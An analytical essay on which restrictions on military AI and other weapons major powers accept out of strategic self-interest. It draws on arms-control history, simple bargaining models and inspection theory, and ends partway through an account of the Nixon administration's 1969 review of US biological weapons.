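# Which AI Restrictions Would Major Powers Accept Out of Strategic Self-Interest?

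## What counts as a restriction, and what counts as accepting one?

In arms control, states that may one day fight each other agree to limit their weapons or military conduct. Powerful states have kept to some of these limits for decades while refusing others that seemed just as humane. Governments now bargain in the same way over artificial intelligence (AI), with equally mixed results. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By the next morning, the United States and Russia had stopped a UN conference in Geneva from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous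 weapons*, 2026).

Strong states may accept restrictions out of self-interest, taking only those that hurt their rivals more than themselves. But many of the same cases could also be explained by states banning what people find repugnant, or banning only what their armies hardly need. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know what a state gave up and how firmly it committed, and neither is clear from a phrase like "supports limits on military AI."

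### What a rule can limit

A restriction, or limit, is any rule against making, testing, holding, using or transferring something. A government may adopt it alone, declare it together with others, or write it into a treaty. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, sorts such rules by the stage in a weapon's life at which they apply. With testing added, the kinds are these:

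- Development: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop germ weapons at all (as well as to make or store them).
- Testing: the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended its members' nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and left them free to test underground.
- Possession: the 1997 landmine treaty obliges its members to destroy their stocks, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 only capped how many battleships each navy could keep.
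- Use: the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925 forbids gas in war.
- Transfer: the Australia Group, an informal club of governments founded in 1985, coordinates export controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons.

The stage a restriction covers matters a great deal to a state. A ban on use alone lets it keep the weapon in case the other side cheats, while a ban on possession does not. Several powers held large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War without breaking the Gas Protocol, which banned only use.

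A state that forbids its companies to export a technology loses some sales but keeps the technology, so nearly all of the burden falls on would-be buyers. Such transfer limits are called non-proliferation rules, and American controls on AI chips are an example. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, which is in the second tier of the American chip designer Nvidia's products, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. It would be strange to say that Washington has "accepted" a restriction here, since the controls restrict Beijing and, at the margin, Nvidia. With any proposed AI limit, it helps to ask early whose freedom it would reduce.

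### Five levels of uptake

Uptake is how far a state goes in accepting a limit. It has five levels.

1. Own policy. A state binds itself and can unbind itself. In the First World War Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet, whose serrated edge made terrible wounds, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they caught with one.
2. Joint statement. Two or more governments declare the same intention without creating a legal duty. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes an undertaking of about this weight from September 2026, though a channel for talking limits nothing by itself.
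3. Binding treaty. A government signs and then ratifies, which makes the limit law for that state. The second step can take a while: the United States signed the Gas Protocol in 1925 and ratified it in 1975.
4. Treaty with inspection. Members also let outsiders in to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both provide for this.
5. Compliance in practice. The state actually behaves as the limit requires.

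The Shenzhen understanding reaches the second level at most. Its terms come from one side's spoken account, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The first four levels measure what a state promises, and the fifth measures what it does. A state can break a promise, and it can also show restraint without having made one. Treaties in force did not prevent gas attacks in the First World War or the bombing of undefended cities in the Second. CNAS lists cases of restraint without an agreement, including American and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. The anti-satellite example is weaker, since both countries tested such weapons during the Cold War. So each case needs two grades, one for the level of the promise and one for whether the state kept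 it.

The higher levels are not necessarily more effective. CNAS compared many historical cases and concluded that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. That may be slightly too strong, since a ratified treaty is more embarrassing to abandon than a press statement, and inspectors can find violations. But treaties also look more effective than they are, because governments sign most readily when they already intended to behave as the treaty requires. A signature is therefore evidence that a government found the terms acceptable, but not that it had to give anything up.

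Verification is any means one party has of finding out whether another keeps the rule, and it does not require inspectors. The American and Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s relied on each side's own satellites. The Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for checking, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. For some limits, the third level is therefore as good as the fourth. For others, such as limits on germ weapons, which a state can make in a building that looks like any other laboratory, the difference is the main concern.

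### The animals' disarmament conference

On 24 October 1928, Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told his constituents a well-known story about why states disagree over which weapons to ban. Newspapers as far away as New Zealand printed it under headings such as *Mr. Churchill's Fable*.

Churchill told a fable about disarmament and hoped nobody would ask him to point out the moral, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Winston's Humor* (1928). The animals in a zoo decide to disarm and hold a conference. The rhinoceros proposes banning teeth as barbarous but keeping horns, which he says are mainly defensive. The buffalo, the stag, the porcupine and the hedgehog agree. The lion and the tiger defend teeth and claws as "honourable weapons of immemorial antiquity", and the smaller cats support them. The bear then proposes abolishing both teeth and horns, and says that animals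 that quarrel could still give each other a fraternal hug. This alarms the turkey. The delegates grow angry and start eyeing one another's horns and teeth, and the keepers have to lead them back to their cages.

The moral is that a rule with the same terms for everyone can burden some states much more than others, which arms controllers would now call unequal effect. No animal proposes anything openly unfair. The rhinoceros would give up its own teeth too, but it does not fight with them. The bear's plan is the most instructive because it is the broadest and sounds the most like real disarmament, yet it would leave the bear in control of the zoo. Churchill's audience probably recognized the bear as the Soviet Union, since the Soviet delegate Maxim Litvinov had proposed complete disarmament at Geneva the year before.

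Churchill also had a current example to draw on. Earlier in 1928, Britain and France had reached a compromise on naval limits and sent it to the other powers. It would have capped large submarines and cruisers with eight-inch guns, which the US Navy wanted for long voyages with few bases on the way. It would not have limited the lighter cruisers that Britain wanted in large numbers or the small submarines that suited France. The United States rejected it that September, objecting that the limits fell on exactly the ships it needed.

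How much a limit burdens a state depends on how heavily the state relies on the forbidden weapon and what it would use instead. A weapon's military utility usually means what it achieves beyond the user's other weapons, so a fearsome weapon may have very little military utility for a country with a full arsenal. For a poorer state or a militia, the same weapon may be the only one within reach. A cheap means of harm that helps the poor more than the rich is called a weapon of the weak. Limits on AI would also affect states unequally. A ban on training models with more than some enormous amount of computing power would apply to Belgium and the United States in identical terms but have almost no effect on Belgium.

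### Who is bound, and who can object

No higher authority governs states, so a treaty binds only those that join it. China, Russia and the United States never joined the 1997 landmine ban, so its duty to destroy stocks does not apply to them. Customary law, which grows out of what states generally do, is a partial exception because it can bind states that signed nothing. But it forms slowly, and a state that objects from the start can usually stay outside it. Members can also leave a treaty. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed.

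Enforcement is even weaker against powerful states. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police. In 1986 it ruled against the United States for mining Nicaragua's harbours and backing armed rebels there. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, complaints of a breach also go to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto and would help decide any complaint against themselves.

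According to CNAS, major powers keep their commitments in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. For example, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Gas Protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it.

The procedure for adopting new rules also matters. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, has 128 member states. They decide by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no state formally objects. Jurist cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to it, but a single state's objection could block such an instrument in the CCW.

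The consensus rule also shapes the wording before anyone objects in public. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a campaigner's account of the last night at Geneva, reports that Russia refused the verb "negotiate". The final text had states "elaborate" an instrument instead and left its legal force for later. Members must agree to start talks, to approve a draft and to adopt it, so an unwilling state can object at any of these stages. When one objection is enough, a second government that dislikes the proposal can keep quiet and let the first take the blame, so silence at the CCW is poor evidence of acceptance.

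States in the majority can leave a consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as the landmine campaigners did, but their stronger text then lacks the militaries that matter most. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, doubts that a ban could be called successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. The consensus rule gives a veto to the governments whose consent is worth having, and it is hard to see how a forum could get their consent without giving them that veto.

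### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Which models qualify changes over time, so any rule about frontier models needs a test for which ones it covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold like that covers more models every year.

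A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still cut off a customer. Rules against spreading a capability therefore have to apply before the weights are published.

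Compute is the specialised chips and processing that developers use to train and run models. Arms controllers like it because chips are physical objects made in only a few factories. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the American equipment that the factories there used. CNAS warned in 2022 that such controls can push the target to build its own industry. China seems to be doing something like this. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply.

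An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person still launches it, but no human decides on each target. Software that recommends targets to an officer for approval falls outside the definition, however much the officer trusts it. A government could therefore promise to keep humans involved in major military operations and still refuse a ban on autonomous weapons without contradicting itself. Autonomy is also hard to detect. As CNAS points out, a "smart" missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one, and a state could change the software after inspectors leave.

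A major power is a state whose participation decides whether a limit matters. For frontier models, the major powers are the United States and China, and a limit that both ignored would restrain almost no one able to breach it. Bessent put China's chip industry "probably many years behind" America's. That is a loose estimate from an official with a policy to defend, but US control over chip exports would matter little if the gap were small. For autonomous weapons, the major powers also include Russia, which makes and uses such weapons in quantity and can block agreement in the CCW alone, and Britain and France, whose arsenals a serious limit would have to cover.

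## When does a limit pay for the stronger side?

A strong state has the most to lose from a rule that takes weapons away, so its consent needs an explanation. Self-interest could explain it in at least five ways, which lead to different predictions about which rule the state will want and how long it will comply.

### Five self-interested reasons

A strong state may gain from a limit on a weapon that helps its weaker rivals more than it helps the state itself. The crossbow let a commoner with a little practice kill an armoured knight. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), a follow-up to their CNAS study, counts the papal bans on crossbows among rulers' attempts to outlaw threats to their own position. A limit on this kind of weapon has to bind everyone, because an agreement among strong states alone would leave their weaker rivals free to use it.

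A limit can also preserve the stronger side's lead. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan roughly three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan accepted partly because an open race against American shipyards would have left it further behind. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, treats arms control as a form of competition in which great powers have often written their existing advantages into the terms. Such a limit suits a leader that expects its rival to catch up, but offers little to one that expects to pull further ahead. A rival that expects to overtake the leader will refuse, which is why Péczeli doubts that Russia and China will bargain while they believe they can outcompete the United States.

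A limit can benefit a stronger state that has already decided it does not want the weapon. According to Péczeli, tight budgets had already cut shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan by 1921, so the naval treaty partly recorded choices those governments had made on their own. She expects the easiest modern limits to follow the same pattern, and gives the American decision not to build nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles as an example. Such a state gives up almost nothing by signing, and the rule may still stigmatise the weapon for a rival that wants it.

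A limit can benefit the stronger side when it fears the same disaster as its rivals. Some satellites in high orbits watch for missile launches, and an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war. Péczeli suggests that the United States, Russia and China promise to keep their satellites some distance from one another's, perhaps 700 kilometres. No side would gain a lead, and each would give up an option that might lead to its own destruction, so the rule should survive a shift in the balance of power as long as the fear lasts.

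Finally, joining may improve a state's standing. Péczeli thinks a visible commitment to arms control strengthens the American position in forums such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and helps keep both American parties behind spending on new weapons. A government that joins only for standing can get most of the benefit from a joint statement, and has the least reason to go further and accept inspections.

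Governments usually act on several of these motives at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and traces all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some officials could support the treaty to make the world safer, and others to hold the Soviet Union back.

### A condition for saying yes

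Most of this fits into one inequality. A state should accept a limit if

r × D > U + M

Here D is the expected harm to the state from others' use of the weapon, so a terrible but unlikely attack may count for less than a moderate and probable one. r is the share of D that the rule removes, U is the military utility the state gives up, and M is the burden of monitoring, including any secrets inspectors learn.

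The reasons above change different terms. A weapon of the weak gives the strong state a large D and a small U. A freeze makes D larger than it looks today, because D then includes weapons the rival would have built later. U is close to zero for an unwanted weapon. Fear of a common disaster also lowers U, because a state would suffer some of the harm from its own use of the weapon. The condition has no term for reputation. Adding one on the left, as a bonus for signing, would make the condition fit almost any signature after the fact.

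Suppose a strong and a weak state consider banning a cheap weapon that matters more to the weak one. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | D | U | M | Net gain at r = 0.6 | Net gain at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 20 | 4 | 3 | 12 − 7 = +5 | 18 − 7 = +11 |
| Weak state | 5 | 10 | 1 | 3 − 11 = −8 | 4.5 − 11 = −6.5 |
| Both together | | | | −3 | +4.5 |

At r = 0.6 the strong state would sign and would pay up to 5 to bring the weak state in, but the weak state needs at least 8, so no payment can produce an agreement. At r = 0.9 the strong state would pay up to 11 and the weak state needs 6.5, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. Their combined gain is zero at r = 0.72, and above that point a payment can produce an agreement.

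The strong state's condition holds for any r above 0.35. When r is between 0.35 and 0.72, a strong state would therefore lobby for the ban in good faith but could not pay the weak state enough to agree. Without payment, the weak state would refuse even a ban that worked perfectly, because 5 is less than 11. If the weak state stayed out, r would also fall sharply for the strong state, which would then be giving up its own weapons for very little.

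Better checking raises r from 0.6 to 0.9, but it may not save the deal because it may also raise M. At r = 0.9, the two states' combined gain is only 4.5. If tougher inspections raise M by 2 for the strong state and by 3 for the weak state, the combined gain falls to −0.5 and the deal fails.

### What makes a weapon bannable?

Scholars who have compared past bans mostly agree that a weapon's military value matters most. In their CNAS study, Scharre and Lamberth ask whether arms control is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's perceived military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and disruption of the political order. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can comply, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states have to agree.

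They built this on two earlier lists by legal scholars. Sean Watts has six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. States resist limits on weapons that work well, that their forces already use widely, or that cause wounds field hospitals know how to treat. In his cases, novelty made some weapons easier to restrict and others harder. Crootof lists eight factors for outright bans: unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, demonstrated usefulness, whether the weapon is the only means to some end, the clarity of the ban, earlier rules on the same weapon, public opinion, and the number and identity of the states that join.

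In the entry on disruptive weapons, Watts finds that powerful states have often tried to limit weapons that might upset the existing balance of power, and have rarely succeeded. Based on the arithmetic above, one reason may be that the weapons a strong state most wants to ban as disruptive are the ones its weaker rivals would be most reluctant to give up.

The lists make it hard to tell self-interest from morality. "Horribleness" covers both a weapon that blinds soldiers, disliked out of revulsion, and one that threatens the ruling powers, disliked out of self-interest. Lamberth and Scharre's best evidence that value outweighs horror is that nuclear-armed states keep their nuclear weapons, while most governments have renounced gas, which is far less horrible. The comparison is good, but it rests on two weapons. The factors also tend to occur together, since armies rarely deploy a weapon that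 works badly, and activists find it easier to stigmatise a weapon that no general will defend.

New weapons are harder still, because nobody knows U yet. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) found mixed evidence and judged agreement unlikely in the near future, chiefly because states were unsure how effective the weapons would be. Lamberth and Scharre likewise expect uncertain states to keep their options open, but they add that a weapon may be easier to ban before armies depend on it. U may therefore grow while a state waits to measure it.

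### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control lies in M. Two rivals could agree to the division of spoils that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race, yet they seldom do. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspections would also reveal other information, which can make a state unwilling to allow them.

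In this model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. An attempt to arm succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. A state that cheats therefore loses the rewards of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, that probability is 0.55 when τ is 0.5 and 0.91 when τ is 0.9. The more a state could gain by cheating, the higher τ has to be to deter it, so every deal needs some minimum level of openness.

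Openness also helps the watching state fight. Past a certain level, that state would gain more by attacking with what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and the inspected state knows this. A deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to detect arming is below that level. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn only whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon.

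Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. It had ended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

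The naval treaty allows a cleaner comparison because the same governments considered limits on ships, aircraft and armies in the same years. They could follow battleship construction through spies and newspapers, without inspectors, but they could not tell a civil aircraft industry from a military one without going inside the factories. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning its small stock of munitions. The tight budgets that Péczeli cites help explain why the powers wanted a naval deal in 1921, but ease of monitoring explains why they limited ships and not aircraft.

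M can also fall. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later agreed on a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to a single production plant and used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed in 1987.

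Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, though officials may also cite secrecy to oppose a treaty they dislike for other reasons. They disagree with Lamberth and Scharre mainly over military value. Lamberth and Scharre think arms control mostly succeeds for weapons of little value, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model states can limit even a decisive weapon if checking is safe. The American–Soviet missile treaties favour Coe and Vaynman, since nobody thought those missiles useless. But several of those treaties set caps, which leave most of U in place. Caps also need less checking, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a state that may openly keep a hundred than to one that may keep none.

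### When civil and military uses look the same

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument about secrets in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector at a power reactor learns little about the rest of the host's military or economy. When the two forms look alike and the technology is used everywhere, inspectors need access across the economy and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and place AI in it. They therefore reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which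 inspects civil nuclear sites.

They class aircraft among the technologies with a clear line between civil and military versions, although Coe and Vaynman found that nobody could draw that line in 1921. So the line can move, including by government choice. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles shared launch arrangements. They became easy to tell apart after the military buried its missiles in remote hardened silos while the civil programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground.

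Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to deliberately do something similar by forming a cartel. Members would give military AI its own hardware or a cryptographic watermark. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this serves the leaders' interests because visible strength deters rivals and a clear line keeps later limits possible. But a state with something to hide would leave the watermark off, and someone would then have to inspect the unmarked systems, which are the ones in the dead zone.

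### Strong states acting together

Two strong states may share an interest in restraining everyone else. The historian Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared that losing it would make war between them more likely. Coe and Vaynman (2015) had applied a similar idea to the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that most states willingly went without the bomb as long as their neighbours did too, and that the superpowers coerced the few that would not. In their account, each superpower needed the other's help, partly to share the burden of coercion and partly so that neither could gain by letting its own friends cheat.

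In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti was not convinced that trouble with newly nuclear allies had driven the United States and the Soviet Union together. He gave more weight to Soviet worries about Germany and to each superpower's ability by then to destroy the other. If he is right, fear of a common disaster was the main motive, and control over weaker states was a by-product. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, asked whether a rising China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. According to a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported against would-be nuclear states, which is a discouraging sign.

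### Paying the laggard

In the worked example, a payment could secure agreement at r = 0.9, but payments between rivals have problems. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between a leader and a laggard towards a breakthrough whose timing neither can predict. Both accumulate knowledge through research. Each piece of basic knowledge brings some benefit, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides. The first to reach the breakthrough gains in every later period, and the other side loses.

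Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. In return, the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap stays constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently. The leader is sure to win, the laggard gets tested knowledge without doing the research, and both have fewer accidents.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree depends on the size of the gap between them. If basic knowledge is worth little, a laggard far enough behind will drop out, with or without a deal. If it is worth more, the laggard keeps racing however far behind it is, and a deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead sees no reason to share. If basic knowledge is worth too much, a deal fails whatever the gap. For one set of values, the deal works only when the leader is two discoveries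 ahead. The laggard defects if the gap is one discovery, and the leader defects if it is three or more.

Oddly, high stakes help the deal. When Stafford and Trager cut the laggard's loss from 4 to 1 in the same example, the deal failed at every gap because the leader had less to fear from a race and stopped sharing.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard can sustain a deal where paying it cash cannot. A laggard that receives a lump sum can keep the money and start racing again. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and races before that point, the leader foresees that too, and the deal unravels backwards from the end. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that the leader still has reason to compensate it. For other parameter values, cash works and knowledge does not. In some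 versions of the model, the deal survives even though the leader cannot see what the laggard is doing, because the laggard saves the cost of research by honouring the deal.

Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civil nuclear help to states that gave up the bomb. Their game ends at the breakthrough, when the loser takes a fixed loss and neither side can act again, but a real laggard would want to know what the winner planned to do next.

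Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but that is a weak guarantee from a state that expects to dominate. The penalty for breaking the promise may look trivial once the state has become overwhelmingly strong, and the people who made the promise may no longer be in office. Patell and Guest think restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that only the United States will build such AI, and easier if rivals doubt this.

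### The objection from norms

All of this takes a state's interests as given and asks which rules serve them. Constructivists object that shared ideas help to shape those interests in the first place. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness explains why governments came to treat it as a separate category of weapon. The Hague declaration of 1899 against gas shells, made before anyone had used them on a large scale, helped to create that category. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), asked why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, in wars such as Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She concluded that American officials had gradually come to regard using them as wrong, or as something a civilised country does not do.

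Norms could affect the condition in three ways. First, they may make a state reluctant to use a weapon because others would be outraged, which is compatible with self-interest. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the moral stigma on the atomic bomb and wanted to break it down, so he evidently saw the stigma as a drawback without sharing the moral view behind it. Second, norms may lower U itself, since an army that thinks a weapon disgraceful will not train with it and will then find it of little use. Third, norms may keep a state from considering the weapon at all, so it never makes the comparison. In the last two cases the condition may still give the right answer, but for the wrong reason.

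To separate the two views, one has to estimate U and D from staff studies and exercises before looking at what the state did. Otherwise, any weapon a state gives up can be judged useless because the state gave it up. The best test is a case where the calculation changes but the rule does not. If new technology makes a banned weapon much more valuable, or an enemy cannot retaliate, a self-interested state should look for a way out of the ban, while a state that has absorbed the norm should keep to it. Private records also help, because officials who ask whether a weapon would work and what the enemy would do in return are calculating, whatever they say in public.

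The broadest evidence of this kind, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, is James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other nearly always broke it too. This supports self-interest as the explanation for compliance, at least with rules about conduct in battle. But democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after the enemy had stopped, which is harder to explain by fear of reprisal. Retaliation in kind is also compatible with norms, since many people regard it as morally permissible.

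Norms also seem to better explain why some bans lead to others. Lamberth and Scharre think ancient prohibitions on poison helped bring about the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and nothing in r, D, U or M refers to the past. Governments may often adopt a rule because it suits them, while later officials, who never saw the calculation, keep it because it is already the rule.

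## Why did strong states give up private warships and biological weapons?

For centuries, a government at war could license private shipowners, called privateers, to capture enemy merchant ships and keep most of the proceeds. Privateering cost the treasury almost nothing and turned merchant sailors into raiders, which suited countries with many ships but a small navy. In the War of 1812, American privateers captured more than a thousand British vessels, several times as many as the US Navy did.

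By the 1850s Britain had the world's largest navy and merchant fleet, so it had little use for privateers and more to lose from them than any other country.

### The Declaration of Paris

Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War, and in 1854 they agreed not to commission privateers while it lasted. They also promised not to seize enemy goods on neutral ships or neutral goods on enemy ships. According to the treaty notes on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the Declaration of Paris of 16 April 1856 grew out of this arrangement. Seven European powers signed it. The declaration, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, abolishes privateering, protects both kinds of goods unless they are contraband (supplies for war), and recognises a blockade only if enough ships enforce it to close the coast.

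Britain's concession was to protect enemy goods on neutral ships. In earlier wars the Royal Navy had stopped these ships and seized the goods, so an enemy could not save its trade by hiring neutral carriers. Britain gave this up largely out of fear of American privateers, according to the historian Jan Lemnitzer (2014) in *‘Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us’*. In 1856 the two countries seemed close to war, and Washington had been using maritime law to try to split Britain from France. British ministers were willing to concede neutral rights permanently if the United States also accepted an end to privateering. Lemnitzer's companion chapter, *‘That Moral League of Nations Against the United States’*, describes the plan as isolating the Americans with new universal rules and then forcing them to give in.

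Neutral rights gave other states a reason to join, since trading states with small navies cared a great deal about their cargoes. As E. D. Adams recounts in *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, the signatories required each state that joined to accept all four rules and promise to sign no later treaty on maritime law that left any of them out. The United States had campaigned for neutral rights for decades and could now get them from the signatories only by giving up its privateers. Nearly all the other maritime states soon joined.

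Secretary of State William Marcy replied in July 1856 that the United States would join if the powers added a fifth rule protecting all private property at sea except contraband. Without that rule, British warships could still capture American merchant ships, while the United States would lose privateering, its cheapest way to capture British ones. Karl Marx, then a newspaper correspondent in London, wrote in *The Washington Cabinet and the Western Powers* (1861) that without privateers the Americans would have had to build a great navy. Marcy's rule would have stopped the Royal Navy from capturing merchant ships, its usual way of attacking an enemy's trade, and Britain never accepted it.

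Five years later, in April 1861, the Confederacy, which had almost no navy, began licensing privateers, and the United States asked to join the Declaration after all. In *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward*, the American minister in Paris reported that Britain and France would agree only if joining had no bearing on the conflict with the South. That condition defeated the purpose of joining, so the United States stayed out.

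The United States never joined the ban, as the naval historian Michael Crawford notes, and it also refused a 1907 Hague convention meant to reaffirm it. But it complied in practice. It had last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812, and in 1898, by which time it had a modern navy, it announced that it would not use them against Spain.

Britain's compliance was less consistent. In 1875 the House of Commons shelved a resolution on the Declaration by 261 votes to 36, but in *General Schenck to Mr. Fish* the American minister in London warned Washington not to take the margin as a measure of opinion there. When war came in 1914, a British judge called the Declaration part of the law of nations, but The Spectator (1919) conceded that in practice it had very soon "had to be superseded". Nobody brought back privateers. The privateering ban, which still suited the leading navies, survived the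 war, while the rule Britain had conceded in exchange did not, although the same governments had signed both. This is good evidence for self-interest, but it also means that Britain secured the ban partly through a promise it did not keep. Steam and iron had meanwhile made converted merchant ships poor raiders, which probably helped the ban last.

### A cheap strategic weapon

The United States began developing germ weapons during the Second World War. By the late 1960s, Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), its stockpile included anthrax and tularemia bacteria for killing, three microbes for incapacitating, and two toxins (poisons made by living things). The Army loaded them into cluster bomblets and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. In Tucker's view, the programme had just reached fruition after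 25 years when President Nixon ended it.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who spent the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the main argument that biological weapons favoured the weak. On a tour of Fort Detrick, the Army's germ warfare centre in Maryland, he asked about a seven-storey building with false windows. His guide, a colonel, said that it made anthrax spores because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should want strategic weapons to stay too expensive for anyone else to afford. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked decades later in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*.

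Officials shared some of this concern. A Johnson administration policy paper, since published by the U.S. State Department, recommended that the United States help keep chemical and biological weapons of mass destruction from additional nations. But it advised against any public effort or approach to the Soviet Union until after a nuclear non-proliferation agreement.

### The review under Nixon

Protest over Vietnam, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides, brought chemical and biological weapons to the president's attention. A nerve gas test in Utah had also apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow, so he asked for a review on 30 April 1969, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Henry Kissinger, the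 national security adviser, ordered one in May. He knew Meselson from Harvard, and Meselson sent him papers.

The resulting options paper, reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), listed arguments for and against keeping a germ stockpile. A stockpile might deter others from using germs, cost little, and take years to rebuild if abandoned. The arguments against were that commanders could not be sure how far the agents would spread, that other weapons already deterred a strategic germ attack, and that a stockpile made arms control harder. The claim that germs were unreliable was disputed, and according to a footnote, tests had shown that commanders could control them outside a strategic attack. In his memo of 17 November, Kissinger told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

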